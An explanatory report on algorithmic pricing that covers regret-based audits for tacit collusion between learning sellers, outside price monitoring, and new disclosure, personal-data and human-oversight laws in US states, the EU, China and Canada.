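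The method misses sellers who would respond to a price cut with a permanent price war, although learning agents rarely end up with that policy. It also requires both sellers' policies, and the authority has to verify that they are the ones in use. A frozen copy is little help in judging an agent that will have learned a different policy by next month. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of sellers. If each seller can choose from 15 prices, two sellers require 225 questions and five require 759,375.

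### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a check that needs only one seller's records. The check measures *calibrated regret*, which is how much more the seller would have earned if, each time it charged a particular price, it had charged the same alternative price instead.

Suppose a shop can charge 8, 10 or 12 for a product that costs it 5. In each of five quiet periods, it charges 10, sells four units and earns 20. At 8 it would have sold eight units and earned 24. By replacing 10 with 8, the shop would have earned 4 more in every period, so its average regret is 4.

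Now add five busy periods in which the shop charges 12. The table shows what it would have earned per period at each price:

| Price | Quiet period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 12 | 7 | 42 |

The shop earned 31 on average over the ten periods. The best single price, 10, would have earned only 27.50, so the shop would pass a test that compared it with one fixed price. But if it had replaced every 10 with an 8 and kept every 12, it would have averaged 33, so its calibrated regret is 2. The comparison has to consider each price the shop charged separately because sellers may know when demand is high, and an honest seller should use that knowledge in quiet periods too.

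In symbols, calibrated regret over *T* periods is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

where pₜ is the price in period *t*, uₜ is the profit that each price would have earned in that period, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it alone.

Some regret is normal while software is learning, but it should shrink towards zero, and some algorithms guarantee this whatever rivals do. Persistent regret is a warning sign because the seller keeps passing up extra profit that it could find in its own data. If both lamp shops charge €40, each has a weekly regret of €112.50, because either could earn that much more by cutting its own price to €32.50. If both charge €30, neither has any regret. The audit compares prices within each period and ignores the prospect of the other shop reacting later, which is what keeps a cartel together.

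A regret test can also catch the high prices that Harrington's proposed ban would miss, because nobody has to decide whether punishment keeps them high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) suggests making shrinking regret a legal requirement for pricing algorithms.

### What the audit needs and how it can err

For each period, the seller has to record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its software would have chosen each price. The probabilities help an auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the software charges 8 in a tenth of periods and sells eight units each time, the auditor divides eight by one tenth, counting 80 units for each of those periods and none for the others. The average over all periods is then eight, which is the correct figure.

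In the 2024 version, the software had to have some chance of choosing every price in every period. Many sellers would refuse, if only because they want prices that end in 99 cents. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this condition by assuming that prices the seller never tries would have been as profitable as they plausibly could be. Suppose the shop could also charge 9 but never does. Customers wouldn't buy more at 9 than at 8, so the auditor assumes that the shop would have sold eight units at 9 in a quiet period and earned 32. This raises the regret for those periods from 4 to 12. The burden of proof is therefore on the shop, which can clear itself only by trying 9.

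The test may need an enormous amount of data. Suppose a seller uses five prices and charges each at least 1% of the time. Under the 2024 formula, the test would need about 350 million periods to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a regret below a tenth of the highest price from one above a fifth. If each visitor counts as a period, a site with a million visitors a day would need almost a year. The test would still be coarse, because a tenth of a €45 maximum is €4.50 per visitor, more than the €2.40 the lamp shop earned from each visitor in the earlier example. The formula gives an amount that is always sufficient, and less may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues agree that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

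An honest seller can fail a regret test just by pricing badly. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available, but the standard is harder on a small shop than on a large platform. A shop that charges less than its most profitable price to win loyal customers also has regret, although its customers benefit, so an authority should check whether prices were too high or too low before accusing anyone.

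Sellers with high prices can also pass, mainly because the auditor doesn't know their costs. In the quiet periods above, a shop with a cost of 6 instead of 5 would earn 16 at either price and have no regret. The 2025 paper shows this problem with two simulated Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.10 and 0.20. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered 0.30 a plausible cost. Making the software log the cost it uses would help, as would checking invoices.

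A pass covers only the prices a seller charged during the audit. The seller's algorithm might behave differently later, so the authority has to repeat the test. One seller's low regret also doesn't guarantee low prices, because a rival can manipulate some low-regret algorithms into charging more. That rival would fail the audit, so the authority needs to test all the main sellers.

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that auditing results is better than banning all exchange of information between algorithms. They prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, sellers in some markets can't fully use what they learn without generating useful information about each other, even if each sees only its own profits. Banning every such signal would therefore also rule out software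 that competes properly. The proof uses specially constructed examples, and it doesn't justify pooling confidential data, which sellers can easily avoid.

### Checks from outside the firm

Researchers without access to a firm can still collect its prices, as the volunteers did with Instacart. Collecting prices at the same moment shows whether customers pay different amounts for the same item, but not why. A firm can't easily deny screenshots of those prices. To find out why the prices differ, researchers first need to compare identical customers to see how much prices vary by chance, and then change one thing, such as the location.

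Detecting small differences takes many volunteers. If basket totals typically vary randomly by €2 either side of the average, it takes about 500 shoppers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 50 cents between two groups. Outsiders also can't run the regret audit, because they don't have the sales figures or the probabilities. And as Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out, a record of prices covers only the situations that happened, not how the software would have reacted to others.

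Some problems can be seen only by looking at several firms together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on agents based on language models, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) stress that failures can arise from interactions beyond any single organisation's controls. One lamp shop can halt its own agent but not its rival's, and it has no right to inspect the rival's logs. An authority that monitors the whole market can see both prices rise to €40 while the cost of lamps stays at €10.

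Prices that move together aren't proof of collusion, since hotels in the same city all charge more during a trade fair. Monitoring works best when the authority also has data on costs and demand. Garra's simulated damages scheme could calculate the competitive price exactly. It imposed penalties mainly when prices stayed high, and the penalties declined as prices came down.

The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. It also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, and now leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Both offers depend on someone at the firm knowing about the problem, and nobody at the two lamp shops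 knows about it.

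## What does the law require of firms that price by algorithm?

The two lamp shops could keep charging €40 without breaking any of the main new laws on algorithmic pricing. Most of these laws apply only to prices set with certain kinds of data, such as a customer's shopping history or a competitor's confidential figures, and the shops' software uses neither. None of these laws requires a person to approve a price before customers see it.

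### Telling customers

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. If a business uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price, it has to display this sentence with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

The law, published as the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025), defines personal data as any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. A browser cookie can therefore count even if the shop doesn't know the customer's name. The lamp shop has to show the notice if it charges a returning customer €2 more because of earlier purchases, but not if it charges everyone €2 more in the evening.

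Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt, and so are lower prices for existing subscribers. Taxi and ride-hailing firms can also use a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. The attorney general must send a warning letter before going to court, which can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A business that adds the notice by the deadline in the letter pays no penalty under this law.

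The EU has had a similar duty since 28 May 2022, under an amendment to its Consumer Rights Directive. Before a consumer buys online, the seller must disclose if it personalised the price through automated decision-making. The seller can choose the wording and doesn't have to explain which data it used. The duty doesn't cover prices that change with demand but are the same for everyone. The directive largely excludes passenger transport, so airlines don't have to give this notice for their fares. Member states set the penalties, but when several countries pursue an infringement together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the seller's annual turnover in those countries.

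Under a disclosure rule, sellers can still set their own prices, and customers who dislike the practice can shop elsewhere. But customers can't learn from the notice New York requires whether they are paying more or less than other people. Three customers who see the same lamp at €28, €30 and €34 would all get the same notice, so it would give the one paying €34 no more reason to complain than the others. People may also stop reading the notice if most large shops display it.

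Retailers object that the notice makes ordinary discounts look suspicious. The National Retail Federation sued New York, arguing that the law compels speech and burdens retailers that use algorithms for legitimate purposes (Morgan, 2026, *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*). A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

### Limits on personal data

Several American states have gone further and restricted the practice itself. The laws differ considerably in which sellers they cover:

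| Law | Sellers covered | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services | Attorney general: up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeats | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Attorney general: up to $5,000 per wilful violation | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Retailers, for groceries and other necessities | Attorney general | Signed on 28 July 2026 |
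| New York State | Most businesses | Attorney general: up to $5,000, then $20,000 for each further violation | Passed on 4 June 2026, unsigned in late November |
| New York City | Businesses that sell to consumers in the city | City: up to $1,000 per violation | Passed on 12 November 2026, unsigned on 4 December |

All five try to ban personalised prices without banning popular discounts. This is difficult because a discount for one customer can have the same effect as a surcharge for another. Suppose a grocer's software predicts that Ana will pay $6 for a bag of coffee and that Ben will go elsewhere unless it costs $5. The grocer could charge them those prices by listing the coffee at $5 and adding a dollar for Ana, or by listing it at $6 and sending Ben a coupon for a dollar off.

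Maryland's law treats these two methods differently. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the law bars covered sellers from using personal data to set a *higher* price for a specific consumer, and it applies only to food exempt from sales tax. It exempts many promotional offers, loyalty programmes and offers to keep existing customers, so the grocer can probably send Ben the coupon but can't add a dollar to Ana's price. According to a survey of state laws in the National Law Review, sellers get 45 days to correct a violation before the attorney general's office can take action, and customers can't sue under the law.

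The Maryland law also bars covered sellers from using data that identify a legally protected characteristic, directly or by implication, if the effect is to deny a customer an advantage that others get. The words "by implication" could cover some proxies, such as a browser's language setting, though a seller might not know that its software had found one.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026) bans retailers and food delivery services from surveillance pricing, which it defines as setting a customised price for a consumer or group of consumers using personal data collected through technology. It allows discounts meant to attract, keep or win back customers, as long as the discounted price is lower than a genuine price that the seller has advertised regularly for a reasonable time. A grocer can therefore offer selected customers less than its regular price, but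 can't invent a $6 price to discount from.

Consumer Reports wants Connecticut to allow such discounts only if sellers publish the terms, because otherwise sellers can secretly profile customers and offer them different prices. It also wants customers to be able to sue, since the attorney general has limited resources.

Other businesses in Connecticut, such as hotels, can still use personal data to raise a price online, but they generally have to disclose it with the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This notice is more useful than New York's because customers learn that they are paying more. It may also deter sellers from raising prices this way, since few would want to put that sentence next to a price.

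New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act allows loyalty programmes and discounts. It also pauses the introduction of new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them, although shops can keep, repair and replace the ones they have, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs the Fair Price Protection Act* (2026). The pause applies to the labels themselves, so it affects a shop even if its software uses no customer data.

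### New York's stricter test for discounts

New York State's pending One Fair Price Act would replace the disclosure law with a ban. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025), covers any price that an algorithm helps to set, if the algorithm uses personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product or service. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

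The bill also changes the definition of an algorithm to expressly include rules generated by a computer. The current law refers to an automated process that "uses a set of rules", so a firm might argue that a self-learning agent built on a neural network has no such rules.

Under the bill, the grocer could send Ben a coupon because he hasn't bought coffee for two months, as long as it discloses that it uses purchase history and offers the coupon to everyone who meets the same conditions. It couldn't use Ben's location or browsing history, or combine his purchases with other personal data. The bill also allows loyalty discounts with published terms, and discounts for groups such as teachers or veterans if customers identify themselves. Insurers are exempt, and lenders can still consider a borrower's creditworthiness.

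A firm can meet these conditions more easily with a written rule than with a learned one. A shop can publish "no purchase for 60 days" as a condition, but a neural network's score for each customer may change every night. The ban on combining data would also affect how a firm selects features. A system that searches one large table of purchases, clicks and locations for useful patterns could break the law even if it only lowers prices, so someone would have to separate the data before training.

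Some uses of sensitive information would probably remain legal. The FTC gives the example of a tool that uses sales of halal meat to help set prices for a group of stores. Each store charges all its customers the same price, so the tool may not need data about individuals, but its prices could still affect one religious group more than others.

Random price tests are harder to classify. Instacart's tests apparently didn't use shoppers' habits or demographics, but a company that keeps each shopper in the same test group needs an identifier for the shopper's account or device. That identifier fits New York's broad definition of personal data. A court would have to decide whether using it only to assign people to groups at random counts as using personal data to set the price. A shop could avoid the problem by changing the price for everyone from day to day.

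The state bill would also make software vendors liable if they showed "reckless disregard" for a client's violations. It would forbid businesses to collect, share or sell personal data for surveillance pricing, so it could apply to a data broker that never sets a price.

### New York City's duty to explain a price

The city's bill, Introduction 891-A, has similar bans and exceptions. It adds a duty to explain, which Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) calls perhaps the bill's most demanding provision. A business that offers a personalised discount must let customers ask which personal data it considered in setting a price, and how. City officials can also demand the data and a description of the procedure.

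A shop with a written discount rule can answer such a question in a sentence. A shop that uses boosted trees or a neural network would have to rely on an explanation tool, and two versions of Shapley values can produce different explanations of the same price. The duty covers only personal data, so it wouldn't help a customer who wants to know why the price is €40 for everyone.

The council passed the bill by 44 votes to 5, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature. The mayor supports it and has 30 days to sign. If he does nothing in that time, it becomes law, according to Wilkins in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. It takes effect one year after enactment. Each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so 1,000 illegal sales could cost a business up to $1 million.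 Small businesses with fewer than 15 locations get one chance to correct a violation within 30 days if they fully repay their customers.

The New York City bill doesn't require a person to set, approve or review any price, although Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, welcomed the vote by saying, "In New York City, algorithms do not have the final say." A business can leave all its pricing to software as long as the software stays within the bill's limits on personal data.

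### Would customers lose their discounts?

Businesses mainly argue that these bans will take discounts away from customers. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who looks at a winter coat without buying it and later receives an offer of 10% off. The council argued that an earlier version of the state bill would have banned this offer, even though the shopper would pay less. According to a memo from the attorney general's office, the version that passed would still prohibit discounts meant to persuade a particular customer to buy an item left in an online basket.

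Grocers also worry about loyalty programmes. Mike Durant, who heads a trade group for the state's food shops, said members were telling him they would stop offering the programmes because the bill's wording was so unclear. The attorney general's office replied that most programmes could continue and that shops could still send "just for you" coupons for items a family often buys (WXXI News, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026).

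Without the coat discount, the shopper who would have received it loses out. But a shop that can identify who needs a discount may also set a higher list price for everyone else. In Dubé and Misra's study of ZipRecruiter, most customers would have gained from personalised pricing but customers as a whole would have lost, so both sides can point to customers who would benefit from their position.

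In the same study, removing features from the model sometimes made customers even worse off, which is a reason for caution about partial bans. A law that allows purchase history but not location or browsing data might have the same effect in some markets. Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect prices.

Average prices are only part of supporters' case for a ban. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) argued that personalised pricing rewards firms for collecting as much data as they can, which threatens people's privacy and puts small shops at a disadvantage. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the city council that using people's personal information to set prices is unfair and should be illegal. On this view, a ban can be worthwhile even if some customers lose a discount.

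Compliance also costs firms money. They have to work out which data feed their pricing software, trace where the data came from and redesign the system to remove anything illegal. Morgan notes that Meta still had substantial problems complying with American limits on its data use two years after regulators imposed them in 2019. The duty to answer customers' questions adds to the work. Answering the city's demands for data could cost a firm more than the fine.

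Differences between laws make this worse. The Partnership for New York City (2026), a business group, warned that firms facing separate city and state rules might end all pricing programmes that use customer data. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, also objected to a patchwork of local laws. A lawyer at EPIC said in November that dozens of other states planned similar measures (EPIC, *New York City Will Ban Companies From Setting Variable Prices*), so the problem is likely to grow. A single federal law would simplify compliance but could be weaker than the strictest state laws.

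Enforcement may be the harder problem. Customers rarely know what others paid, and Morgan points out that controlled tests with volunteers take a lot of time and money. Levine asked the council to let customers sue, but the city's bill leaves enforcement to the city. The duty to explain prices could help somewhat by giving customers and officials evidence they can't get from screenshots.

### Shared software and competitors' data

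Other laws apply to software that connects competing sellers. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". The law defines this as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. It applies to all industries, and the data doesn't have to be secret.

Using such an algorithm isn't illegal in itself. AB 325 prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether it includes, for example, a marketplace giving worse placement to sellers who reject its suggestions. AB 325 also makes it easier for people who suspect a conspiracy to get their case past its first stage. California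 also introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of its competition law.

If the two lamp shops rented the same agent in California and it read both shops' public prices, the agent could count as a common pricing algorithm. Even then, the shops would be liable under this law only if someone could prove a conspiracy or coercion. If each shop had its own software, that software might not meet the definition.

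Some states have stricter rules for rents. Economists advising the Biden administration estimated that algorithmic coordination cost American renters an average of $70 a month, according to Morgan. The New York State Senate's *Section 340-B* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025, covers software that collects rents or similar data from at least two owners or managers, analyses the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. It prohibits vendors from using the software to facilitate an agreement not to compete. If landlords knowingly or recklessly set rents on the software's recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, even if they never communicated with each other.

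On 29 September 2026, in a case brought by RealPage, a federal court temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing the part of the state's algorithmic rent-pricing law that applies to landlords. The judge found that software's price recommendations are commercial speech and that the law probably restricts too much of that speech, because it doesn't distinguish between public and confidential data. A landlord could break the law by following the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse published rents. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and the rule for vendors remains in force, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026).

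Two neighbouring states' laws may be easier to defend because they focus on confidential data. Since 1 January 2026, Connecticut has banned the use of software that processes competitors' non-public data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave a home empty. The ban exempts reports that only publish existing rents in aggregate. New Jersey's law on rent software, the FAIR Act, starts on 1 July 2027 and also focuses on competitors' non-public information. It exempts spreadsheets that don't use AI and need a person to analyse them, a rare case of human involvement helping to decide whether a pricing tool is legal.

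The New York ruling could also weaken the limits on personal data. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) argues that if a price recommendation is speech, any law restricting such recommendations must be a reasonable fit for its purpose. The decision is preliminary, and the judge described it as a close call. It concerned advice to landlords, so it is less clear how its reasoning would apply to an agent that changes a price without recommending it to anyone.

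### When a person must be involved

European law comes closest to giving customers a right to human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

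A personalised price clearly involves automated processing, but many such prices don't affect anyone enough to qualify. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that personalised pricing could have a significant effect if, for example, very high prices in practice exclude someone from certain goods or services. Charging one person €2 more for a lamp wouldn't meet this standard, while pricing someone out of a flat or essential insurance probably would. Charging a poor family 5% more for groceries every week falls somewhere in between, because each increase is small but the total over a year may be significant.

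The Court of Justice has made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by calling their software's output a recommendation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay a loan, and the bank turned the customer down. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

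The same reasoning might apply to a vendor that calculates a price for each customer while the shop's staff accept nearly all its recommendations. The price would still need to have a significant effect, but the vendor couldn't rely only on a staff member's click on "approve". Under the authorities' guidelines, human oversight must also be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer with 1.7 seconds per price would probably not meet that standard.

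Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable the people in charge to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to staff with suitable training and authority, but those staff don't have to approve each output. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms.

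Most pricing is outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Mistakes there can leave people without cover or lead to discrimination against those who are ill. Pricing for lamps, hotel rooms, air fares and car insurance isn't on the list. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

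### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies on government algorithms with research on how people use automated advice. The policies relied on people to notice and correct mistakes, but the research suggested that people mostly can't do this reliably. Green concludes that such rules create a false sense of security and make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the agency can point to the person in charge. That person may then take the blame when something goes wrong.

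Green writes about governments, whose decisions can send someone to prison or stop their benefits, but the argument also applies to pricing. If a rule required a person to approve all 17,000 of the fashion platform's daily prices, that person would click through them and correct few. The company could then cite the approvals as evidence of control. The experiments on overrides support part of this argument, since people who adjusted a model's estimates made them slightly less accurate.

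One reply is that a person can still catch mistakes that nobody programmed the software to recognise. During the Sydney hostage crisis, it took a person to realise why so many people wanted to leave the city centre. Removing the duty to have someone in charge wouldn't make the software safer, and a firm might simply save the salary.

Green's evidence arguably counts mainly against oversight that nobody has tested. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A regulator could seek similar evidence from a large retailer by planting wrong prices among the real ones and measuring how many the staff catch. Article 14 doesn't require such evidence, although it mentions automation bias.

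Green's criticism applies less to the GDPR right to contest a decision than to a duty to approve every price. A reviewer who responds to a complaint has one case to review, a reason to doubt the price and probably more than a few seconds. But customers can't contest a personalised price if they don't know it is personalised, so this right depends partly on the disclosure rules.

### China, Canada and plans in the EU

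China limits both personalised prices and some uses of automatic repricing. Since November 2021, its Personal Information Protection Law has prohibited firms from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. More detailed rules on internet platforms took effect on 10 April 2026. They prohibit platforms from using data on people's willingness to pay or shopping habits to charge them different prices for the same product under the same conditions without their knowledge.

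The platform rules also protect sellers' control over their own prices. A platform can't force its sellers to turn on tools that automatically match or cut prices, even if the tools use no personal data. This protection covers pressure on sellers to charge less, not agents that learn to charge more.

Canada has not gone as far. Its Competition Bureau held a public consultation on algorithmic pricing in the summer of 2025 to learn how firms use it and what risks it creates. The consultation imposed no new duties, and Canada's general competition law still applies.

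The EU may add to its rules through a planned Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 on issues including unfair personalised pricing, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text before firms had to follow it.

### An agent with no personal data and no secrets

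The agents at the two lamp shops read each other's public prices and charge every customer the same amount. Here is how the main rules would apply to them if they operated in each of these places:

| Rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure in New York and the EU | No, because the price isn't personalised |
| State and city limits on personal data | No, because the agents use none |
| California's AB 325 | Only if the shops share an algorithm and there is a conspiracy or coercion |
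| Laws on rent software | No, because the shops sell lamps |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | No, because the agents make no decision about an individual |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No, because lamp prices aren't on the high-risk list |

Under general laws, the shops still can't mislead their customers or agree with each other on prices. Many American states also limit price increases on essential goods during an emergency, no matter who or what sets the price. But none of these laws clearly makes it illegal for two agents to learn separately that €40 is more profitable than €30.

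Some proposals would apply to an agent whatever data it used. New York City's Introduction 892 would prohibit grocery shops from raising the price of any item more than once in 24 hours. The rule would be easy to check, because an inspector would need only a record of prices and when they changed. It would stop repeated increases within a day, but it wouldn't limit how high a price could go. If the same rule covered lamps, an agent that raised a lamp's price by 50 cents a day could still take it from €30 to €40 in 20 days.
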